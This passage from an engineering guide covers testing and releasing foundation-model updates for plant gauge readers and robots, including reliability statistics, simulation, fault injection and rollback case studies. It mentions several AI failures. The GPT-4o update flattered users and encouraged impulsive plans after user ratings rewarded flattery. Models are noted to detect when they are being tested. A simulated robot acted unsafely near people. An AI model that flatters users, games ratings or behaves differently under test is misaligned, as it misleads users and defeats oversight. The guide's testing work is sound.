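Butler and Finelli do allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years. A gauge reader looks like such a system, since the robot returns to each gauge only every six hours and a computer can process stored photographs much faster. However, they point out that testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the test. At the plant, two technicians have to read every photograph.

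Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different route. They calculated how long software is likely to keep working if the observer knows nothing about it except that it has run for some time without failing. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least another t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer could give it an even chance of lasting another billion hours only after seeing it run for a billion hours without a failure, or with very good reasons for confidence beforehand.

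In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubts then shift to the test equipment and the method of judging the answers. For instance, if one label in 1,000 is wrong, the plant will struggle to establish a miss rate much lower than that, however many images it runs. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

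Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach, arguing that software doesn't have the same chance of failing every time it runs, because its memory and surroundings change. In their example, a program that mishandles 29 February and was started on 1 March 2016 would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then failed on 29 February 2020. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, doesn't accept failure rates based on such statistics, while IEC 61508 does.

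The objection is a good reason to distrust a service record on its own. A plant that started using a model in April has no evidence by September of how it performs in winter fog. The objection is less persuasive when staff draw test images at random from all the conditions in which the robots work, because the random selection justifies the calculation for those conditions even if the software is completely predictable.

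To achieve the low failure rates that the higher safety levels require, the plant has to rely on the protective layers. Engineers have decades of failure data for simple parts such as pressure switches and relays, and they can analyse a hardwired trip in a way that nobody can yet analyse a large neural network.

### What the old version's record is worth

A year of good service is weaker evidence than an operator may expect, even for the old version of the model, let alone the next one. The fleet takes about 4.2 million readings a year, but only an out-of-limit reading can be a dangerous miss. If 50 independent out-of-limit conditions occurred during the year and the model reported them all, the record supports a miss rate below about 6%.

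Daniels and Tudor say that a reliability claim applies only to the version tested, so the count of tests starts again with each new version. If something changes during a test, they allow engineers to keep the earlier data, provided the engineers can explain why the change doesn't invalidate it. Nobody can yet give that explanation for new weights. Littlewood and Strigini say that even a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that only a long period without a failure caused by the repair can give much confidence that it hasn't.

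The supplier's history of good updates doesn't add much evidence either. Littlewood and Strigini give (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) as the expected probability that a development method will succeed next time if it has succeeded n times out of n, again assuming no other knowledge. After four good updates, that is 5 in 6, which leaves a 17% chance that the fifth is bad. They also point out that there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so it isn't clear that the earlier successes are relevant.

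The plant can carry over some of the record by comparing the versions directly. The new version's miss rate can't exceed the old version's miss rate plus the share of images that only the new version misses. If the new version introduced no misses on 600 independent images, that share would be below about 0.5%, so the plant could claim a miss rate no higher than roughly the old rate plus half a percentage point. Even if the old version had been perfect, a comparison of this size couldn't support a claim better than 1 in 200.

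Bayesian methods offer a more systematic way to use earlier evidence. An assessor first states how likely each possible failure rate seems, called the prior, and then updates those probabilities with the test results. But hardly anyone can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a solution called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and of all the priors that fit them, the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. Researchers have applied it to a system that replaces an older one in the same setting, as at the plant.

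Suppose the engineers can defend one belief, that there is a 90% chance that the new version misses no more than 1 in 10,000 out-of-limit readings. They want to be 95% sure that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000. The odds in favour of the lower rate start at 9 to 1, and after n tests without a failure they are:

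9 × (0.9999 ÷ 0.999)ⁿ to 1

The engineers need about 830 tests, instead of 3,000, to reach the required odds of 19 to 1. If they could defend only a 50% chance, they would need about 3,270, so the earlier evidence would not reduce the number of tests.

The result then depends on the evidence for the 90%. Four good updates would justify about 83% at most, and only if the engineers had shown that each of those versions missed no more than 1 in 10,000, which would have taken about 30,000 tests per version without a failure. In practice the method is more useful for preventing exaggerated claims than for reducing testing.

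A later paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), treats the statistical model just as pessimistically, so an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent can still reach a conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability that software will keep working without failure. A plant manager may find this more useful than a failure rate because it can cover a definite number of future readings.

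### Comparing versions in physical trials

Photographs are cheap to test, but when a model moves a robot, somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt. Suppose a builder can afford 100 trials of each version, and the new one succeeds in 90 and the old one in 85. The 95% margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.09

The uncertainty in the difference is about nine percentage points either way, so the new version could be anywhere from 4 points worse to 14 points better. The builder would need about 680 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points.

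With an ordinary statistical test, adding trials after a close result and testing again increases the chance of getting a significant result by luck. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a sequential test called STEP that accounts for this repeated testing. The evaluator sets the permitted error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand. The software then calculates, for each possible pair of success counts, whether to stop and declare one version better or to continue.

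STEP saves many trials when the difference is large. Two versions of a towel-folding model succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each, and with STEP the testing could have stopped after 19 trials of each. Small differences are still hard to detect. Another model's success in placing a carrot on a plate fell from 68% to 59% when the researchers changed how often distracting objects appeared. The STEP result was still undecided after 100 trials in each condition, and the researchers estimate that settling a real gap of that size would take about 500. They warn that an undecided result doesn't mean the two are equal. For a builder who has to approve an update, an undecided result means the trials haven't yet given a reason to accept it.

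Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) is a good example of how to run such trials. Large behavior models learn to control robots from demonstrations of many tasks. The researchers trained several on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared them with models trained for a single task. They ran 1,800 physical trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones, generally 50 physical or 200 simulated trials for each combination of task, model and condition.

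The people running the physical trials didn't know which model was controlling the robot. They tried every model from the same starting position, in random order, before moving to the next position, so that a change in lighting, for example, wouldn't favour one model. To restore a position, they compared the live camera picture with a transparent image of the intended scene and moved the objects until the two matched.

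After further training on each task, the large behavior models did better on average than the single-task models. But on one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the large behavior model did significantly worse. It succeeded in only 33.5% of trials, and in 89 of 200 the robot never left its starting position.

To check the scoring, the researchers also had a second group review about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical trials. This group disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of them. A builder would need more accurate scoring to detect a change of one percentage point. In the study, published in *Science Robotics* in 2026, the researchers warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they use too few trials.

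Two newer methods reduce the number of trials further. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, which can give partial credit for completing some of the steps in a task. It works like a series of bets that the new version is better. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1, and each pair of trials multiplies it by:

1 + ξ × (new version's score − old version's score)

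The scores and ξ all lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is the fraction of the stake that the evaluator bets. If the new version is no better, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check the stake after every pair of trials and stop when it reaches 20.

The researchers reanalysed five of Toyota's physical tasks. The original plan required 500 trials in total, while STEP would have needed 376 and N-SCORE with partial credit 286. The corresponding totals in simulation were 2,000, 1,280 and 598. But partial credit is risky for safety. A robot that completes nine of ten steps and then drops a load on someone shouldn't score 90%, so the builder should set a separate pass mark for forbidden events.

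AnyRank, published in October 2026, extends N-SCORE to more than two models and was up to 50% more efficient than existing rigorous methods. It can use simulation results to choose which model to test next, and its guarantee against wrong rankings holds even if the simulation is poor. A good simulation can save few trials, as in a towel-folding comparison where it reduced the total from 204 to 195. A builder choosing among several candidate updates could use AnyRank to drop the worst ones early.

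These methods test whether one version is better, but the builder usually needs evidence that the new version isn't unacceptably worse. The builder should be able to adapt N-SCORE by adding the permitted margin to the new version's score in each bet and limiting the size of the bet so that the stake can't become negative. The trials would still have to be comparable. If staff test the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, when the motor is warmer and the sun is lower, the statistics can't separate the effect of the update from that of the time of day.

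## Testing the update on the equipment itself

Stored photographs test how well a new version reads dials. In service, its readings also have to cross a network, work with the site software, reach the control room in time and make sense to the person on shift. CISA and its partners recommend testing AI first on infrastructure meant for testing, where simple tests are quick to repeat, then on more realistic equipment outside production, and only then in production. The early steps can't hurt anybody because nothing moves, and a fault found overnight on a server costs far less than one found on a site visit.

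### From recorded inputs to the live plant

| Step | What is real | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded inputs | The model and the photographs | Wrong readings, changed formats, slow answers | Effects of the model's own actions; today's lighting and equipment |
| Simulation | The model and perhaps the robot's software | Behaviour in scenes too rare or dangerous to stage | Problems that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
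| Real controllers connected to simulated equipment | The model, controllers and alarm software | Late or malformed messages, wrong units, failed fallbacks | Worn brakes, wet floors, dirty lenses |
| Supervised trials on site | Everything, for a few hours | Glare, radio dead spots, true stopping distances | Rare faults and other seasons |
| Shadow running | Live inputs, for weeks | Disagreements between versions in ordinary conditions | What would happen if anyone acted on the new answers |

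If the plant keeps photographs only after the site software has compressed them, replaying them can't test a change in compression, so the plant should save the raw camera files and their timestamps. Replaying a recorded hour at its original pace will also show what happens when 12 robots upload together, which sending photographs one at a time won't. A model that reads video needs recorded video, because a single frame leaves out motion. Fu and colleagues used clips of circular, linear and Vernier instruments moving at various speeds, and the models struggled to follow the motion.

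A builder with few photographs can add a public set such as *InSituMeasure* (2026), which contains 2,922 tasks based on real industrial images of eight kinds of instrument. Some of the questions can't be answered from the image. But suppliers can train on public images, so a good score on them is weaker evidence than a good score on the plant's own gauges.

Simulation is most useful when a model moves something. In Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, a simulated arm carries a workpiece to a target while a worker enters the area in different ways. The engineers added checks that could override the arm's AI controller, then ran 10,000 scenarios and counted how many ended safely and how many completed the task. Every check made the arm safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone, but they sometimes intervened when the controller would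 have managed safely without them. A builder could run the same scenarios on the old and new versions and also count the interventions. If the checks intervene more often with the new version, it is worse than the old one, even if every scenario still ends safely.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real controllers to a computer that imitates the sensors and motors. The integrator could put a robot's computer, the site gateway and a spare alarm screen on a bench and simulate pressures that nobody would allow in the plant. CISA and its partners point out that virtual controllers make this testing faster when the physical effects don't need modelling. However, a virtual controller won't reveal a sticking relay.

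Integrators can automate some of these checks. *Continuous Integration and Deployment in Manufacturing Process Design* (Hader, Tekin and Schlund, 2026) describes a small robot arm that helps a worker mount ski bindings. Whenever someone changes the arm's program, a server compares the robot's safety settings, such as its maximum speed, with an approved copy. The server repeats the comparison at regular intervals and alerts the integrator to any difference. It also runs the new program in a simulator to check that the arm stays out of forbidden zones. The comparison of settings would work equally well for a robot that runs on a foundation model. The simulated run would be weaker evidence, because a model, unlike a fixed program, may take a different path on the next run.

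Supervised trials on site should start with an empty area, reduced speed and someone at the emergency stop. A few dozen trials can't establish a low failure rate, but even the first can reveal that the robot loses its connection behind a steel tank. Recent models often detect that they are being tested, so realistic inputs are better than staged scenes and files with names like "test_17".

### What shadow running misses when the model moves something

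The two weeks of live photographs in the plant's plan are an example of shadow running, in which the new version receives real inputs but only the old version's outputs are used. Shadow running suits a gauge reader because the robot takes the same photograph whichever version reads it, so the new version gets exactly the inputs it would get in service.

A shadow run differs from service in some ways. Staff don't respond to the new version's reports. If the site software sends the robot back for a second photograph whenever the model declines to answer, the new version also never gets the second photographs it would have triggered. Before starting, the integrator should send the new version an out-of-limit photograph and confirm that no report reaches the control room, because if reports can get through, the new version is already in service.

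A model that controls an arm partly determines what its camera sees next. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the model chooses an action, the surroundings change, and the model chooses again from the new picture. Suppose the new version would move the arm a millimetre too far left at each of 50 steps. In service, the errors could add up to five centimetres and the arm would miss the handle. In shadow running, the old version controls the arm and keeps it in the right place for every picture, so the log would contain 50 disagreements of one millimetre and no miss.

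The log can also show a large disagreement when both versions would succeed, for example by reaching for a bottle from different sides. Shadow running can still catch late commands, malformed commands and commands that are plainly wrong in the present scene, such as walking forward when somebody is in the way. The builder has to let the new version act, either in simulation or on a robot with people kept away, to find out where its choices lead.

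### Letting the model act in a generated world

Conventional simulators need engineers to build every object, and they handle soft materials and liquids poorly. A newer approach uses a world model, which generates the video a robot's cameras would record after each action. The robot's control model, called a policy, acts on the generated video as if it were real.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's robotics team compared simulated robot trials with more than 1,600 real ones, using eight versions of a control model and five tasks for a two-armed robot (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*). To simulate the trials, the team trained the company's video generator, Veo 2, further on robot data. For familiar conditions, they generated eight seconds of video from each of 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged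 whether the robot succeeded. The simulated trials ranked the versions accurately. Predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were lower.

The team also edited the starting pictures to add a coloured cloth, soft toys or an unfamiliar object, then rebuilt the edited scenes on a real table. For the best version of the control model, predicted and real success across these changes had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. For each kind of change, the team looked for the largest real difference in success that the predictions had put in the wrong order. These differences averaged six percentage points. The predictions were less useful for comparing versions on unfamiliar objects, because all the versions did badly.

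Generated scenes are particularly useful for tests that could injure someone. In one scene, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The team reproduced both situations with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. A test that only asked the model whether a scene looked dangerous would have missed these faults, because they depended on what the robot did next.

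The system often had difficulty simulating contact with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Simulating episodes of more than a minute was still a goal.

Later systems run for longer, and some match real results more closely. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generated 4,186 trials of 30 seconds each for eight control models, starting from the first images of real trials. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a public leaderboard of physical tests, and the work took the equivalent of 100 hours on one H100 chip. In *ProWorld* (2026), the correlation was 0.95 over 12 pairs of model and task. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models using 324,000 generated clips and found that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run mattered more than producing realistic pictures.

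A high correlation can still be of little help with an update. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six control models, but its world model received the first picture and each control model's sequence of actions. The control models couldn't respond to the generated pictures, so the test has some of the same weakness as shadow running. A supplier's update may well get into new situations or exploit a flaw in the simulator, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions may misrank a version that does either.

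The most worrying results come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested seven world models on 20 simulated two-arm tasks. The highest correlation between a world model's success rates and the reference simulator's was 0.597, whereas rerunning the reference simulator gave 0.942. Part of the difference from *RoboWorld* probably comes from how the correlations were calculated. Zhang and colleagues compared control models within each task, while Jeon and colleagues compared overall scores, in which errors on individual tasks can cancel out.

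Zhang and colleagues also chose 60 pairs of similar scenes where a control model succeeded far more often in one scene than in the other. The world models understated the difference in 95.2% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the success rate in the reference simulator from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. The researchers picked these pairs because they were difficult, so the 95.2% figure doesn't describe ordinary scenes, but an acceptance test has to find sharp changes like these.

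The direction of the error also varies. Google DeepMind's system predicted too little success, while *ProWorld* predicted too much for control models that rarely succeed. Its fitted line predicted a success rate of about 18% for a model that never succeeds in reality. Adding failed attempts to the training data lowered this to about 11%. A builder can therefore use a generated world to find dangerous behaviour and decide where to focus its physical trials, but it shouldn't accept an update on the basis of a success rate predicted there.

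### How a slower answer makes a safeguard too close

An update can make unchanged hardware less safe even if every answer is correct. Suppose a camera and a model detect people approaching a robot arm and stop it. The arm has to stop before anyone can reach it, so the detection zone must begin far enough away. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula in the 2024 edition of the standard:

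S = (K × T) + D + Z

S is the required separation distance. K is the person's approach speed, normally 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the time the whole system takes to respond. D allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it acts, and Z allows for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

If the old version stopped the arm in 0.5 seconds, a person could walk 0.8 metres in that time. A new version that takes 300 milliseconds longer allows 1.28 metres:

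extra distance = 1.6 metres per second × 0.3 seconds = 0.48 metres

The arm, brakes and camera haven't changed, but the detection zone now begins almost half a metre too close. The integrator has to enlarge the zone, make the system faster or reject the update. If the hazard is a robot walking towards the person at one metre per second, its movement adds at least another 0.3 metres, bringing the shortfall to at least 0.78 metres. The standard doesn't cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, according to the preview from iTeh Standards.

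Engineers take the highest of ten measurements as T. That makes sense for a mechanical brake but is risky for a hosted model. If one answer in 100 arrives 300 milliseconds late, ten measurements will miss the problem about 90% of the time. Even thousands of measurements can't set an upper limit on a future network delay.

A timeout can set that limit. If the robot's controller stops the arm whenever no fresh answer has arrived for 200 milliseconds, the engineers can calculate T from the timeout, the controller and the brakes. A slower model then causes more unnecessary stops instead of late ones. The integrator should test the timeout by deliberately delaying answers, and should check that an answer about an old picture doesn't count as fresh.

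### How a worse controller uses up a trip's safety margin

Suppose instead that a model only adjusts a chemical process, and an independent trip shuts the process down if the pressure gets too high. Each time the pressure reaches that point, the process places a demand on the trip. For a trip that acts rarely:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability that the trip fails on demand

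| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Demands per year | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability of failure on demand | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hazardous events per year | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Average interval | 1,000 years | about 167 years |

The trip works as well as before and would pass every test, but the hazardous event is now six times as likely. To restore the old rate, the plant would need a trip that fails only once in 600 demands. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets a threshold of one demand a year, above which engineers express a safety system's reliability as failures per hour. An update that pushed demands above that threshold would also require a new calculation.

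An advisory gauge reader can have the same effect. If staff used to lower the pressure when the reader reported a rise, and the new version no longer reports it, the trip has to act more often.

A site trial is unlikely to reveal the change directly. At 0.6 demands a year, there is a 55% chance of seeing none in a year. The engineers can instead count how often the pressure passes a lower warning level, first in a process simulation and then on site. Suppose this normally happens once in two weeks, but happens six times in two weeks with the new version controlling the process. If the events are independent, chance alone would produce at least six in only about one in 1,700 such trials. This count is a useful warning as long as the smaller excursions have the same causes as the large ones.

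### Introducing faults on purpose

CISA and its partners write that adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the overall system to fail. They want operators to include these failures in their safety and incident procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. Deliberately causing faults (fault injection) tests whether those procedures work.

The integrator should start by testing a lost network connection. The 12 robots take 480 photographs an hour, so an hour without a connection leaves 480 readings waiting. When the connection returns, the software must label each reading with the time of its photograph, not the time the answer arrived. Otherwise, the control room may mistake an hour-old pressure for the current one. The integrator should also test a very slow connection, because software that copes with a complete break may wait forever for a late answer.

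To test the cameras, technicians can put greasy film over a lens, shine a lamp on a dial or turn the camera slightly. They should also make the camera repeat an old picture. The model may read that picture perfectly, so improving its accuracy won't help. The site software has to detect that the picture hasn't changed.

Malformed answers are harder to arrange because the integrator can't make a hosted model produce them on request. A small program can take the model's place and return an empty answer, two numbers, "about 6.2 bar", or a correct reading labelled with the wrong gauge. It should also return "6,2", which some software will read as 62. In each case, the site software should mark the reading as missing and prompt someone to check the gauge, not silently keep the last good value.

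The integrator doesn't have to repeat every fault test for every update if the fault-handling software is unchanged. But a short selection is worth repeating, because the new version may fail in a way nobody thought of last time.

The protective layers need to be tested while the model's output is wrong. While the stand-in program reports normal pressure, a technician applies test pressure to the trip's own sensor until the trip acts. Typing a high value into the software would leave the sensor and its wiring untested. This test can shut down the plant, so the operator should run it during a planned stop or have a safe procedure for testing the trip without closing the final valve. Similarly, a robot's laser scanner should stop the robot for a test object while the model is commanding it to keep walking.

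### Testing how staff respond

A correct report is useless if nobody acts on it in time. Suppose the level in a tank takes eight hours to fall from its limit to a dangerous point. If the robot photographs the gauge just before the level reaches the limit, six hours can pass before the next photograph, which leaves two hours for the report, the decision and the repair. If the new version returns a blank for that dial, someone also has to walk to the gauge and read it within those two hours.

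With five false alarms a day and 50 real out-of-limit conditions a year, only about one report in 38 is real. An exercise that everyone expects would show little about how staff treat the other 37, so the test should take place during an ordinary shift. Staff should know such exercises happen, but not when. The shift supervisor knows the time and steps in before anyone operates a valve because of a simulated report.

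The test should use reports as the new version will produce them, with its wording and its usual number of blanks. Observers should record when someone notices the report, whether that person identifies the right gauge, and when someone reaches it. They should also stop the readings and time how long it takes anyone to ask where they are. If nobody asks, the site needs an alarm for missing readings. A few staff should also read gauges by hand, because the fallback depends on people who can still do it.

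### A test sheet for one site visit

The sheet below is for a site visit to test the plant's gauge reader, after the new version has passed on stored photographs and before two weeks of shadow running. The visit takes place during a planned stop of the equipment that the trip protects, while the rest of the plant runs normally. Staff read gauges by hand throughout. The numbers are illustrative.

| Test | Method | Pass mark |
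|---|---|---|
| Identify the system | Read the version identifier from a live answer; compare the robots' safety settings with the approved copy | Both match |
| Read live gauges | Both versions and a technician read 40 gauges, including all those with two scales | No dangerous miss; the right scale every time |
| Time the reports | Send an out-of-limit photograph from all 12 robots at once | All 12 reports arrive within two minutes |
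| Cut the network | Disconnect it for 30 minutes during a round | An alarm within five minutes; late readings carry the time of the photograph |
| Slow the network | Delay answers beyond the timeout | The system marks the readings as missing |
| Degrade the camera | Use greasy film, glare and a repeated old picture | A correct reading or a request for a manual one |
| Send malformed answers | Return ten prepared answers from the stand-in program | Ten requests for manual readings; no old values |
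| Test the trip | Apply pressure to its sensor while the stand-in program reports normal readings | The trip acts at its set pressure |
| Test the scanners | Place a test object in each robot's path, with the model connected and disconnected | Every robot stops within the approved distance |
| Test the staff | Send one simulated report without warning | Someone checks the right gauge within 30 minutes |
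| Stop the readings | Withhold all readings without telling the control room | Staff start manual rounds within 15 minutes |
| Leave the site safe | Remove the stand-in program and test settings; put the old version in charge | One normal reading from each robot reaches the control room |

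## Releasing the update, watching it and going back

After the site visit and two weeks of shadow running, someone at the plant has to decide whether the new version may report to the control room. OpenAI faced a similar decision in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Automated evaluations and a small user trial had gone well, but some expert testers thought the model behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company released the update anyway because the trial users had liked it. It began withdrawing the update four days later.

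### The acceptance record

The acceptance record sets out what the operator accepted, on what evidence and for how long. One person should decide whether to accept the update. At the plant this could be the operations manager, who can also pay for manual rounds if the update is rejected. The engineers who ran the tests sign only for the accuracy of their results.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Accepted system | Identifiers of the model version, instructions, image preparation, site software and list of limits |
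| Evidence | Change description, impact analysis, results on the 6,000 images, site test sheet, log of the shadow run |
| Known weaknesses | More blank readings than the old version when the sun shines on the dial |
| Objections | A technician expects the blanks to distract the night shift; the manager will review this after two weeks |
| Restrictions | One robot at first; staff read the seal-oil tank by hand; no control over valves |
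| Way back | The last accepted version, its settings, and the date until which the supplier guarantees access |
| End of acceptance | After 12 months, or earlier if a listed event occurs |
| Signatures | Operations manager for the decision; test engineer and process safety engineer for the evidence |

The entry for objections is there because of cases like GPT-4o. A vague worry needn't block an update, but the manager should have to answer it in writing.

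Acceptance lapses when anything in the first row changes, even if nobody at the plant changed it. It should also lapse if the nightly check detects a different model. The same applies if the supplier withdraws the old version early, because the manager accepted the new version partly on the understanding that the plant could go back. Acceptance for a single gauge lapses when staff replace the dial or move the robot's viewing position. The record should include the fallback for when acceptance lapses, which will often be manual readings.

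Updates may be frequent. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI website, analysed 143 updates from five AI companies between October 2023 and January 2025. That is nearly two per company per month, although some only made an existing model available in a new app.

### One robot first

CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), written with the FBI and an Australian agency, advises software makers to release an update to a few customers or systems first, which engineers call a canary release. If that goes well, the maker gradually extends the release, with a way to stop it quickly in case of trouble.

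At the plant, the integrator could switch one robot to the new version for two weeks, then three robots for a week, then all 12. This works only if the builder's software can select a model version for each robot. If all the robots use an alias, such as Google's "latest" names, they all change at the same time.

For the first two weeks, the old version should keep reading the first robot's photographs too, and the control room should get a report if either version finds a reading out of limits. This adds 960 requests a day and catches any dangerous miss that only the new version makes. A model that moves an arm can't have this kind of backup, because only one version can control the arm at a time. Its first release should be at reduced speed, with people kept out by a guard that doesn't depend on the model.

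Two weeks with one robot provide little evidence about dangerous misses. The robot takes 960 readings a day, so if 0.5% are out of limits, it will encounter about 67 such cases in two weeks. Even if the new version misses none of them, the miss rate could still be as high as about 4.5% (3 ÷ 67) under the zero-failure rule. It could be higher still, because the cases may not be independent. A single gauge that stays above its limit throughout would account for 56 of the 67.

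More robots would gather cases faster, but even all 12 would produce only about 806 in two weeks, enough to support a miss rate below about 0.4%. The first robot alone would need 312 days to produce the roughly 1,500 cases needed to support a rate below 1 in 500 (0.2%). It would take longer in a plant where out-of-limit conditions are rarer than 0.5%.

The release therefore can't replace the regression suite, which has 600 out-of-limit images with known labels. But it can expose conditions that nobody photographed, such as a new floodlight reflecting off a dial, and it quickly reveals frequent problems. If 1% of readings were false alarms, the first robot would raise nearly ten on its first day.

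### When to stop

The plant should set the stopping conditions before the release, because a manager who has already spent two months on an update will find it easy to explain away a day of bad results.

| Sign on the first robot | Limit |
|---|---|
| Dangerous misses | One |
| False alarms | Four in a day |
| Blank readings | Twice the old version's share over three days |
| Late reports | One that takes more than two minutes |
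| Unexpected version identifier | One |
| Doubts among staff | One technician who thinks the readings are wrong |

If a robot reaches any limit, it returns to the old version until an engineer has found the cause. If the plant accepts five false alarms a day from the whole fleet, each robot's share is about 0.4. Assuming that alarms are independent, a version that kept to this rate would produce four or more false alarms in a day on one robot only about once in 1,100 days, so the limit will rarely stop a good update.

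Software can apply most of these limits faster than people can. The exception is the limit on dangerous misses, because a miss shows up in the control room as an ordinary number. If 0.5% of readings are out of limits and the model misses 2% of those, one reading in 10,000 is a dangerous miss. A technician who checked 20 random readings a day would find one about every 500 days.

Targeted checks are more efficient. Staff can read by hand the gauges where an error would be most dangerous, and compare other readings with any electronic sensor on the same pipe. Site software can flag sudden jumps, such as a pressure that falls from 140 to 9.7 when the new version starts reading the wrong scale. CISA and its partners recommend this kind of anomaly detection, and also recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors. Some of this monitoring has to continue for as long as the version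 is in service, because changes in the plant can make the model less accurate.

### Three updates that companies withdrew

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a plant reversing a foundation-model update in 2026. This is only weak evidence that such reversals are rare, since a plant has little reason to publicise one. The best accounts come from other fields, and of the three below, only the one about GPT-4o involves a foundation model.

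| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Tesla driving software 10.3, October 2021 | CrowdStrike security update, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans | Cars gave false collision warnings and braked for no reason | Windows computers crashed |
| Trigger for the reversal | User feedback and internal monitoring | Customer reports the next morning | Crashes on customers' computers |
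| Release to start of reversal | Four days | Less than a day | 78 minutes |
| Recovery | About 24 hours | A corrected version from the second morning | About 99% of Windows sensors online after ten days |
| Gap in testing | No release test for flattery | A fault after waking from a low-power mode | A data field that the tests never really used |

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The trial before release also relied partly on user ratings, so flattery raised the update's score instead of being caught as a fault. A plant could make a similar mistake by monitoring only response times and blank readings, which would not show that the first robot was reading the wrong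 scale.

OpenAI also wrote that it had mostly used its evaluations of hallucination (invented answers) to track progress rather than to block releases. It promised to change this, but a plant still shouldn't assume that a supplier's own tests would stop the release of a version that invents gauge readings.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and it started the full rollback on Monday. Changing the instructions was a sensible stopgap for a chatbot, but at the plant a hurried change like that would be another untested update. Staff should read the affected gauges by hand instead.

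Tesla released version 10.3 of its beta software to a limited group of drivers on a Saturday night. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) explains that two chips could stop communicating with each other after the car woke from a mode in which one chip was asleep. The neural networks that process video then ran inconsistently, and the car could falsely detect an impending collision. According to NDTV (2021), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said internal testing couldn't cover every hardware configuration in all conditions.

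Within hours of the first reports, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On others it disabled collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored older software, or did both. Disabling automatic emergency braking stopped the false braking but left drivers without a protection they might have needed. Control room staff would face the same trade-off if they muted a robot that kept raising false alarms.

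The release covered 11,728 cars, and Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been related, about one for every 300 cars. It knew of no crashes or injuries. If a fault appeared on only one robot in 300, it would have about a 4% chance of showing up at a plant with 12 robots. The machine builder therefore has to collect reports from all its customers. The plant should also make sure that the first robot goes through ordinary restarts and charging during its two weeks.

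CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of an attack. The faulty file described suspicious activity for it to look for. The company released the file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file crashed more than eight million computers, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported. Withdrawing it protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but didn't repair those it had already crashed.

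The file used 21 data fields, while the software supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody had noticed because all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike also relied on a test from March and on four earlier releases that had gone well. A gauge test suite with no two-scale dials would have the same kind of gap as those 12 test cases.

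CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it extended both precautions to these smaller files only afterwards. The plant's staged release therefore has to cover the machine builder's instructions and settings as well as the model.

### A rollback plan for the plant

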